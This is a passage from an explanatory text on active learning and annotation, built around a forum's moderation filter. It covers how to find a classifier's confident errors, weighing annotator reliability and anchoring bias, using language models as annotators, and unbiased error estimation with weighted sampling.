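People can also look for errors themselves instead of waiting for a program to choose samples. Attenberg and colleagues tried this with two classifiers meant to keep advertisements away from hate speech and adult content. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each real error. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

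The researchers revised the scheme several times. In the first version, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and always claimed the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for missed offensive pages and for wrongly flagged harmless ones. It also paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so a mistake made with 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents.

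For comparison, student interns checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of classifier scores. This turns up more errors than a uniform sample because it includes more pages with uncertain scores. The classifier was still wrong on a smaller share of these pages (16% for adult content and 9% for hate speech) than of the pages the paid workers submitted (over 25% and 27%). A quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with full confidence, while most errors in the random sample were close to the border between the classes.

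Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on the pages the workers found. It classified other such pages well, which suggests that the original classifier had missed whole kinds of page rather than isolated oddities. The new model helped little with the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample helped little with the workers' pages. Fixing both kinds of error therefore requires both random sampling and a search by workers.

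The 27% is the success rate of people who were trying to fool the classifier, so it does not estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. Attenberg and colleagues also did not show that adding the errors these people found to the training set improves the classifier. They warn that training on too many extreme mistakes can make some models much worse.

Later projects gave the searchers more help. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, Vandenhof (2019) shows workers a simple rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident answers, and challenges them to find examples that contradict it. On the forum, the rule might be "comments that mention an oven are harmless". *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest in which participants searched an existing collection for pictures that leading image classifiers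 got wrong.

### Searching by algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a program to search for confident errors, so people only have to label the examples it picks. The program needs the model's answers and confidence scores but not its training data or internal workings, so it suits a forum that buys its filter from another company. It searches only among confident answers in one class where mistakes are serious, such as comments the filter classifies as harmless.

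The program first divides these comments into groups with similar content and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then has to decide which group to sample next, given the errors found so far. This is known as a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After one label from each group, the program picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

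$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of labels in the group that revealed errors, $N_i$ is the number of labels in the group and $N$ is the total. The full version also subtracts labelling costs and allows for groups running out of errors. Suppose the forum has used 40 labels. One group has 3 errors in 20 labels, so it scores 0.15 + 0.61 = 0.76. Another has no errors in 5 labels, so it scores 0 + 1.21 = 1.21 and gets the next label. If more labels in that group reveal no errors, its second term shrinks and the program returns to the first group.

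The method assumes that confident errors occur in clumps and that the available features can distinguish those clumps. If either assumption is false, the search does no better than picking at random.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, product reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. For the pictures, they trained the classifier only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. They counted answers with confidence above 0.65 as confident and labelled 20% of those. On the pictures, the method did better than choosing at random, starting with the least confident of these answers, or choosing the images least like the training data. It sampled heavily from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and less from white cats.

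These conditions favour the program. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the errors by removing subgroups from the training data, which produces the kind of clumps the program looks for. The labelling budget was also generous, since 20% of the forum's confident comments would be 19,600 labels.

Once the program has found a productive group, it tends to stay there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran the same kind of search on cats and dogs, and most of the first five errors were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. The search counts the fifth tabby as a success equal to the first, although it reveals almost nothing new. They therefore measure a set of found errors, $S$, by how well it covers the confident answers:

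$$U = \sum_x c(x) \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer for sample $x$, and $\text{sim}(x, s)$ is the similarity between $x$ and a found error $s$. A second, nearly identical tabby adds almost nothing to this total. Bansal and Weld's search picks the sample with the highest expected gain, and it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit method on the four datasets. The bandit method also scored lower than starting with the least confident answers. The comparison favours Bansal and Weld's search because they scored both methods on a measure that only their search tries to maximise. But for a forum that wants to know what kinds of threat its filter misses, coverage matters more than the number of errors.

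Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to searching for confident errors as such, since even a well-calibrated model makes some. If the filter's average confidence in the 98,000 comments is 99.5%, we should expect about 490 errors even with good calibration. They propose looking instead for overconfidence, where the model makes more errors than its confidence implies. The slang cluster is an example, since its 1,000 comments should contain about five errors at 99.5% confidence but contain 200. Looking for such clusters seems a better use of labels than collecting isolated mistakes, many of which no amount of training would prevent.

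Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), went on to retrain the model on what the search found. They trained a classifier on pictures of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on pictures that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. Each round went like this:

1. For each test picture, a program lists the pictures that look most similar to the classifier.
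2. It makes a second list from captions that five people wrote for each picture.
3. It picks the 100 confident answers for which the two lists differ most.
4. It adds those pictures to the training set, with labels taken from the captions, and retrains the classifier.

At first, wrong answers about the three missing classes made up 51% of the test set. The version that added only pictures of those classes cut this to about 9% by the ninth round, but it assumes that someone already knows which classes are missing. A version without that assumption took 16 rounds to reach about the same level.

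The classifier also became less confident in its remaining errors, mostly within the first few rounds. A few examples of an unfamiliar kind of threat might therefore be enough to bring the rest into the ordinary queue.

People did much more work than providing 100 labels per round. The captions came from an existing dataset, but a new project would need up to 5,000 of them for each test set of 1,000 pictures. Since the captions also supply the labels, the project would already have paid people to identify every picture.

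### A second model as a checker

A second model can check all 98,000 confident comments, which are too many for any team of moderators to review. Moderators then label only the comments on which the two models disagree. Suppose the second model disagrees with 88% of the filter's errors and 2% of its correct answers. Moderators would review about 2,400 comments and find 431 of the 490 errors, far more than they would find in a random audit of the same size.

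Real checkers vary greatly in how many errors they miss. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had small language models solve maths problems and asked a second model whether each solution was right, without showing it the correct answer. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. They attribute this to better models making subtler mistakes. On the forum, a checker that accepted 55% of the confident errors would miss about 270 of them.

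A stronger checker accepted only about 5% of wrong solutions to a set of harder problems. But it rejected 46% of all solutions when 39% were wrong, so catching nearly all the errors meant sending many correct answers for review.

Using the checker for training and measurement as well brings back the problem of the overlooked group. If only rejected answers get corrected, the errors that both models share never enter the training set. Rajput and colleagues retrained small models on corrections of rejected answers, and the models got worse with every source of corrections tested. In one experiment, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. They ran each experiment only once and used models well behind the current best, so the large gap matters more than the exact figures.

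The gap can also be large outside mathematics. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a model judge with full human review of AI agents that handle customer transactions. The judge caught fewer than a quarter of the recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed.

### Choosing a remedy and deciding when to stop

| Remedy | Finds best | Main weakness | Estimates the overall error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
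| Fixed random share | Common errors of any kind | Needs thousands of labels for rare errors | Yes |
| Group-wise sampling | Small groups with many errors | Needs clusters that separate those groups | Yes, with weights |
| Search by people | Errors that someone can imagine | Pay and feedback need careful design | No |
| Second model | Errors that the two models don't share | Shared errors stay hidden | No, unless people also audit the answers it accepts |

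For most projects, a fixed random share is the best starting point because it requires no assumptions about where the errors are. Dividing that share among clusters adds little work once the project has embeddings. A second model is worth adding if people also audit some comments on which both models agree. Paid searches suit very harmful errors that are so rare that random audits would be far too expensive.

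The forum still needs a rule for when to stop looking for errors. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest stopping when a new kind of failure has become unlikely enough. They start from the Good–Turing estimate of 1953. It approximates the chance that the next sample will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of samples. If an audit of 600 comments turns up three errors of three different kinds, the chance that the next comment contains a new kind is about 3/600, or 0.5%. If all three errors involve the same slang, the estimate is zero, although with so few errors it is very rough.

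If a forum recalculates an upper limit on this chance after every comment and stops as soon as the limit looks low enough, it will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues give an algorithm whose limit holds at every step with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so testers can check it as often as they like. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple correction for repeated checking. An extension lets a cheap, imperfect model do part of the labelling and people do the rest.

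The basic method assumes samples come at random from the same mix of cases the system will face in use. A forum could meet this condition by auditing a random sample of current traffic, but the limit would stop applying once users adopted new slang.

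## Putting the questions to people

Uncertainty sampling sends people the comments that the filter is least sure of, and people often find the same comments hard. This problem doesn't appear in many experiments because a program looks up each answer in an existing set of labels, which the researchers treat as correct. In a live project, uncertainty sampling can fill the training set with the annotators' least reliable answers.

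### Errors and time on selected samples

Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, measured how often two annotators disagreed on the sentences that query by committee would pick first. The annotators, both doctoral students in astrophysics, marked phrases such as telescope names and types of galaxy in the same 1,000 random sentences from astronomy papers. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them. The students' disagreements made up 16% of the phrase count in the top 100 sentences, compared with 13.5% in the full set. Almost all of these disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

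The students also tended to spend longer per word on the sentences that the models disagreed about, but active learning still saved time overall. In a real run with the same students, the model needed about 24,000 words of selected text to reach a given score, compared with 39,000 words of random text. Each selected word would have to take over 60% longer to cancel that saving, and the average times in the study differ by less than 50%.

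For the larger *dopanim* dataset (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 student assistants identified animals in about 10,500 photographs, choosing from 15 easily confused species. Here too, images picked by uncertainty sampling had taken longer to label than random images, by almost a second on average. The model still learned more per label from the uncertain images, but in this experiment it trained on the true species rather than the students' answers, so the result doesn't reflect any extra mistakes the students made on those images.

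When Romberg and colleagues asked users of active learning about obstacles, the main one was hard cases, followed by involving several annotators. About a quarter of users had adopted the method partly to find difficult examples for their annotation guidelines. A forum could use it to improve its rules in the same way, since a comment that is hard for both the filter and the moderators to classify may point to a gap in them.

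### Who should answer

Crowdworkers are cheap enough to ask in large numbers, but there are fewer people to choose from for specialist tasks. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2023) worked with ten employees of a financial company who looked for emails that might leak confidential data. For privacy reasons, these analysts saw only subject lines and file names. Three each trained a model alone, two swapped models halfway through, and five trained one model together. A single highly skilled analyst achieved the best results. Agreement within the group fell over the eight rounds.

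This is weak evidence against groups in general, because there was only one group and two votes out of five, less than a majority, were enough to flag an email. The study does support testing annotators before relying on them. In the animal study, the students' accuracy varied widely, averaging 66% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Herde and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with a student's score on a short wildlife quiz and with how often the student gave the same answer when an image came up twice, both of which are easy to check.

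### Letting people say "unsure"

Experts can be unsure too, and a form that only allows yes or no doesn't record their doubt. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) took 50 knee X-rays whose labels in a public collection counted as clearly positive or clearly negative for arthritis. They asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images again on a scale that included a doubtful grade. Before discussion, the three readers' agreement on the yes-or-no question was only 0.38 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance. After discussion, the panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. The panel may have used a different standard from the original labels, but a model trained on those labels would have learned definite answers for many images that these readers considered doubtful.

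Annotators can also state how confident they are. In the animal study, students moved a slider for each species they thought possible. Their more confident answers were more often right, though they overestimated their accuracy at the top of the scale. Weighting votes by these confidence ratings raised the trained model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points when each image had five labels, but lowered it by 0.7 points when each image had one random label. The gain was 9 points on a version of the data that deliberately kept only the worst label for each image.

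Chung and colleagues put the analysts' confidence into the query rule itself. Their idea is that the best question is one where the model is unsure and the person is likely to be sure. The program scores each unlabelled email as

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{diversity} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{model uncertainty} + C$$

where $\alpha$ starts near 1 and falls as labels accumulate. The last term, $C$, guesses how confident the analyst will be, using the emails that the analyst has already labelled:

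$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \min_l \left( d_l \, \frac{\beta}{\beta + \text{conf}_l} \right)}$$

$d_l$ is the distance from the new email to labelled email $l$, $\text{conf}_l$ is the analyst's stated confidence in that label, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high for emails that resemble one the analyst labelled with high confidence.

With this term, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leaks found with the share of alerts that were right, was about 10% higher than without it. The analysts were also more confident with the term in the first five rounds, but their confidence then fell to about 60% with or without it as the questions got harder. They did not give significantly more correct labels. When the distance is zero, $C$ takes its highest value whatever the analyst's confidence was, so an exact copy of an email that baffled the analyst is wrongly counted as an easy question.

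A bigger problem is that the least accurate analysts were the most confident. Chung and colleagues split the analysts by how well their final models performed. The better half gave more correct labels but reported lower confidence. In the weaker half, higher confidence was associated with fewer correct labels. A forum that weighted votes by stated confidence could therefore give the most weight to its worst moderators, unless it first checked whether each moderator's confidence matched their accuracy on some trusted labels.

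### How many labels to buy

Suppose three moderators label the same comment as a threat or harmless, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So three labels raise the accuracy from 70% to 78%. The benefit of more votes depends on how good each one is:

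| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The forum can get the same result as three votes for less money by asking two moderators first and a third only if they disagree. If each moderator is 70% accurate, the first two agree 58% of the time, so the forum needs an average of 2.42 labels instead of 3.

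People's errors are often not independent. Suppose moderators are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the comments but only 10% of the time on the rest, because those use slang that most of them misread. Each moderator is right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right only 74% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 75%. Unclear instructions also cause shared errors, and uncertainty sampling makes the problem worse if it fills the queue with comments that use slang.

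In the animal study, single labels were right 67% of the time, and the majority vote of five labels was right 81% of the time. This is close to the 80% the formula gives for five independent votes between two classes. Independent voters choosing among 15 species should do better, because their wrong votes would be spread over many answers, but the students mostly mistook animals for the same lookalikes. Two votes were no better than one, because when they disagreed, the only way to choose between them was to guess.

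Repeat labels also use money that could pay for labels on new samples. A model trained on the majority of five labels per image got 80.3% of test images right, and one trained on the true species got 89.0%. A method that estimates each annotator's reliability during training reached 79.3% with one label per image and 83.0% with all five. With such a method, one label each on many samples can be nearly as good for training as a majority vote of five, at a fifth of the price. The method needs a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Even in the one-label version, the students had each supplied over 500, more than most moderators would in the first rounds of a small project.

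### When most people miss the same thing

When people look for something rare, extra votes can make the label worse, as in the last row of the table above. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes missed even more, and the share rose with the number of voters. People who rarely see a positive case become more willing to answer "negative", and because their errors lean in the same direction, voting doesn't cancel them out.

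Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. One-fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. With yes-or-no answers, labels based on nine votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. One remedy was to raise the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the practice images that give users feedback. This reduced misses but caused more false alarms. Another was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correct the answers with

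$$\ln \frac{f}{1 - f} = a \ln \frac{p}{1 - p} + b$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $f$ the corrected one. This resembles temperature scaling with a shift added, and a program fits $a$ and $b$ on images with known answers. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.1$, for instance, a 40% chance of cancer becomes 67%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

The team corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of the corrected answers, and then corrected the average. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The second correction was necessary because the first alone left the labels far too cautious. Image classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels also missed the fewest cancerous cells of any trained with the 20% feedback.

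This bias is likely to be strongest in a forum's random audits, where moderators may read hundreds of harmless comments in a row. If an audit finds no threats, that may be partly because the moderators have stopped expecting any. An easy precaution is to mix in some known threats and tell moderators afterwards whether they caught them.

### When to keep the disagreement

Voting assumes that one answer is right. Moderators who disagree about an insult may simply have different standards, and a majority vote then deletes the minority's view from the data. *Consistency is Key* (2023) suggests telling such differences from mistakes by comparing how much annotators agree with each other and how consistently each one answers when asked again. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, they probably hold different and possibly equally valid views. If they also contradict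 themselves, the item is very ambiguous or the labelling is poor.

The forum could test this by showing each moderator 50 old comments a second time. If moderators contradict their earlier answers, clearer instructions might help. If they repeat their answers but still disagree with each other, the forum needs to decide on a policy or use a model that represents more than one view.

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) builds such a model for active learning. A single network has a separate output for each annotator and learns to predict how each person would label a text. On two datasets, it estimated uncertainty much better than a model with a single output. When it chose queries using the entropy of the whole group's predictions, it performed about as well as a model trained on every annotator's labels, while saving up to 70% of the labelling budget. The forum would still have to decide which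 comments to remove, but it could see that a comment offends a third of its moderators instead of recording it as harmless.

### How suggestions pull the answer

Many labelling tools show the model's answer and ask the annotator to confirm or correct it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Some groups saw themes suggested by a language model and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if three of them chose it.

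Crowd annotators' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without suggestions, and by 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident.

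The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. In 200 quotes, the unassisted crowd found 4 in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while a crowd with suggestions found 19. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's average F1 score, from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the labels they had influenced. This rise came entirely from changes in people's answers, though the lower score doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, because the task was subjective.

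Active learning makes anchoring more dangerous because it selects the samples for which the model's suggestions are worst. Suppose a well-calibrated filter is 55% confident in its suggestion. Moderators working alone would be right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the filter's. If each moderator adopts the suggestion half the time, a single label is right 62.5% of the time. A majority of three is right 64% of the time, compared with 78% if they worked alone, because all three saw the same suggestion. The filter then trains on its own guesses, recorded as human judgements.

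Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what makes people accept wrong suggestions. In their randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. A tool should therefore make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it, and requiring moderators to write a reason only when they disagree makes rejecting harder.

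One precaution is to collect the person's answer before showing the model's. Baltay and colleagues did this with 51 high-school students, who judged the 50 knee X-rays with and without a classifier that was right 70% of the time according to the public labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier. On the 27 images that the radiology panel considered clear, it rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection, so students could get credit for copying its mistakes. Twenty-seven images are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the study does show that a forum shouldn't judge a labelling tool by labels that share the tool's errors.

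The safest choice for uncertain comments is to show no suggestion. Suggestions make more sense for long, routine jobs where the model is usually right, such as outlining objects in a picture. Labels for a test set should always come from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

### Fatigue

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in active learning. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) mentions an earlier study in which a constant stream of queries reduced annotators' awareness of what was going on. The falling agreement among Chung and colleagues' analysts might reflect fatigue, lower motivation or the lack of feedback.

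*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) proposes choosing who answers each question based on each annotator's past accuracy, mood and tiredness. This led to fewer labelling errors than using past accuracy alone. However, the annotators were simulated, with tiredness set to lower their performance by 2% or 4%, so the result shows only that the program can use such an effect if it exists.

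Legg, Smith and Downing deal with fatigue less directly in *Visual analytics for collaborative human-machine confidence in human-centric active learning tasks*. Their tool lets both the person and the model report their confidence, and they found that using these reports made the classifier more robust to wrong labels caused by doubt or tiredness. The reports only help with tiredness if tired people notice that they are less reliable.

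The forum can take some simple precautions whatever the size of the effect. It can shuffle each batch so that the hardest comments don't all come at the end of a shift, and repeat a few comments to see whether a moderator's answers become less consistent. It can also keep sessions short. More than half of the respondents in Romberg and colleagues' survey would accept a day's wait between rounds, so there is often no need to finish a batch in one sitting.

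### Language models as annotators

Romberg and colleagues' survey also appeared as *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?*, and most respondents thought the answer was no. They most often predicted that language models would do at least some of the annotation. In the usual arrangement, several models label everything, and people label only the items where the models' confidence is low or their labels differ.

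Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes a workflow of this kind for marking names in text. Three to five freely downloadable models label each passage, and a program combines their answers with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, assuming that the guesses are right.
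3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the annotators that now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Weighting annotators by accuracy can overturn a majority. If one annotator who is right 90% of the time labels a comment "threat", and two who are right 70% of the time label it "harmless", the comment has a 62% chance of being a threat, assuming both labels are equally common and the annotators' errors are independent. The method also gives each label a probability, so people can check the least certain ones.

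Honnibal tested the workflow on two small datasets, one of news text and the other of technology posts. The combined models, with rules and word lists from a coding assistant added, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one dataset and beat it on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. People then spent 10 to 20 minutes on the most uncertain items, and the final labels had 50–60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These savings are large, but Honnibal's company sells annotation software, and results from two small datasets may not carry over to a task as subjective as recognising threats.

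The savings depend on models making different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time on the forum's comments. The table compares independent errors with a case where all three models are wrong about the same 5% of comments and make their other errors independently:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 5% of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the models disagree | 27% | 14% |
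| Wrong labels among the unanimous ones | 0.1% | 6% |

The shared errors halve the number of comments that people have to label, so the process looks cheaper and the models look more reliable, but the share of mistakes among the accepted labels is about 40 times as high. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness because, without trusted labels, it estimates reliability from agreement.

The experiment on conversation themes suggests that such overlap can be large. The Llama model had an F1 score of 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were treated as correct, but 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's labels. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people. *JABER* (2026) extends the concern to mixed teams, since people and models can also share a bias. It treats quality control as a series of decisions in which the system can accept a label, ask for another check, replace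 the label, send it to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. A system that doesn't account for shared bias becomes too confident and stops checking too early.

Romberg and colleagues are also cautious, and cite a study in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. Honnibal recommends making some trusted labels, which doesn't take long with good tools. As with a single checking model, the moderators should make these labels without seeing the models' answers, and should include some comments on which the models agree. In the example with shared errors, the models would be wrong on about six of a random 100 such comments.

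## Measuring whether the labels helped

After paying for labels, a team needs to know how often its filter errs in ordinary use, and whether spending the same money on labels for randomly chosen examples would have produced an equally good filter. The team can't measure either directly from the labeled examples that the filter selected for training.

### Why the test set must be random and separate

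In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, the forum's filter misclassified 800 of the 2,000 low-confidence comments and 490 of the 98,000 high-confidence ones. Its overall error rate is therefore 1.29%, but moderators who label only the low-confidence comments would measure 40%.

Testing on chosen samples can also make a worse filter look better. Suppose a new filter makes 400 errors on those 2,000 doubtful comments and 980 on the rest. Its error rate on the doubtful comments is half the old filter's, but its error rate over all the comments is 1.38%, slightly higher than the old filter's.

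The test set also has to stay out of training. A large network can learn to classify every training comment correctly, so its error rate on those comments may be zero even if it misclassifies new ones. Using the test set to pick settings or thresholds also makes the error rate look too low, but to a lesser degree. The forum should draw its test comments at random before the first round, take them out of the pool and rarely check the results on them.

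When errors are rare, estimating the error rate precisely takes many random test labels. With 1,000 of them, the forum's estimate has a 95% margin of about 0.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.29% could come out as 0.6% or 2%. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points takes about 12,000 labels. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out that research on active learning has mostly ignored the need to label test data, because experimenters can use enormous test sets that someone else has already labelled. They cite a 2019 paper by Lowell and colleagues that calls this need a major barrier to using active learning in practice.

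### Weights that remove the bias

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show how to get an unbiased error estimate from chosen samples. The quantity they want is the population risk, which is the model's average loss over all the data it could meet:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a sample, $y$ its true label and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how bad the prediction is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $r$ is the error rate. Most researchers estimate it with a plain average over the $M$ labelled samples:

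$$\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_{i_m}$$

where $i_m$ is the sample picked in draw $m$. This average is correct in expectation for random samples and usually too high for chosen ones, since query rules pick hard samples. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks for images. Two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

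Their correction, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), multiplies each loss by a weight $v_m$ before averaging:

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \mathcal{L}_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + s_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q(i_m)} - 1\right)$$

$N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ the total number of draws and $m$ the position of the current draw. $q(i_m)$ is the probability that the query rule would pick sample $i_m$ in that draw. Before draw $m$, $N-m+1$ samples remain, so random choice would give each a chance of $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. A sample's weight is below 1 if the rule gave it a higher chance than $u_m$, and above 1 if the rule gave it a lower chance. The factor $s_m = (N-M)/(N-m)$ shrinks the correction as the labels cover more of the pool, and all the weights are 1 once people have labelled everything.

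Take a pool of four comments and two draws. The rule picks the first comment with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.2:

$$v_1 = 1 + \frac{4-2}{4-1}\left(\frac{1/4}{0.5} - 1\right) = 0.67$$

$$v_2 = 1 + \frac{4-2}{4-2}\left(\frac{1/3}{0.2} - 1\right) = 1.67$$

Suppose the filter is wrong about only one of the four comments, A, so the true error rate is 25%. The rule picks A first with probability 0.5, and the estimate is then 0.67/2, or 33%. Suppose also that if the rule picks another comment first, it has a 0.6 chance of picking A second. If it does, A's weight is 0.56 and the estimate is 28%. If the rule never picks A, the estimate is 0%. These three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimate averages exactly 25%. The plain average is 50% whenever A is one of the two comments picked and 0% otherwise, so it averages 40%.

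The method requires every unlabelled sample to have some chance of selection in every draw. A rule that always takes the 100 least confident comments breaks this condition, and weighting can't correct for that afterwards. If the forum never samples its confident comments, LURE gives an average estimate of 0.8% instead of 1.29%, because the 490 errors among them are never counted. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two easy ways to change such a rule: pick at random with a small probability and follow the rule otherwise, or turn the rule's scores into probabilities with a softmax and draw from those. Either way, the forum has to record each selection probability when it makes the draw.

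### Correcting the bias during training

The same weights can be used in training, so that the model minimises an unbiased estimate of its loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that this clearly helped linear regression, which fits a straight line. Unusual points are overrepresented among the chosen samples and pull the line away from most of the data. With the weights, the line came close to the one that labelling the whole pool would have given.

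They expected neural networks to benefit too, but training with the weights made a network with about 80,000 parameters slightly less accurate on handwritten digits. The difference was statistically significant. In variations with clothing pictures, balanced classes or Monte Carlo dropout, results with the weights were similar to those without them or slightly worse.

They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Choosing hard samples makes the training loss overestimate the loss on new data, while overfitting makes it underestimate that loss. A straight line can hardly overfit, so removing the selection bias leaves little error. A flexible network overfits heavily on a small training set, and choosing hard samples counteracts this. They found that the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign for the digit network, but that the overfitting bias was much larger for clothing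 pictures.

If this is right, a network that overfits less should benefit from the weights. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this with networks that average the predictions of their shallower and deeper layers. The averaging starts by favouring shallow layers, which can only represent simple functions, and shifts towards deeper ones as data accumulate. On regression datasets, these networks overfit less than networks with dropout, and the weights removed the bias from the error estimate. However, training with the weights did not change performance on test data.

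Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but add variance, and that these effects offset each other. The added variance can be large. If 90 labels have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 5.5, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 31 labels. Murray and colleagues also dispute that overfitting can cancel a selection bias, because they regard overfitting as a form of variance, which can only add to the error. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, partly because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two biases was larger in these networks. Under either explanation, a forum with a neural filter should train on the labels without weights and use the weights when estimating the error rate.

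### Importance-weighted active learning

Weighting is simpler for a stream, where the program decides whether to query each sample as it arrives. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) describes an algorithm that requests a label with probability $p$ and gives the labelled sample a weight of $1/p$. A labelled comment that had a 10% chance of being queried gets a weight of 10, because on average it stands for ten such comments, nine of them unlabelled.

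They prove that if $p$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the method eventually finds the best classifier of the type being trained. Plain uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee, as the example of the missed group showed. In the worst case, however, the method could need $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many when $p_{\min}$ is 10%.

A second version keeps every classifier whose weighted loss so far is close to the best, and sets $p$ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new sample. If all the remaining classifiers make the same prediction, $p$ is zero, which is safe here because the label couldn't help choose between them. With high probability, the best classifier is always among those that remain.

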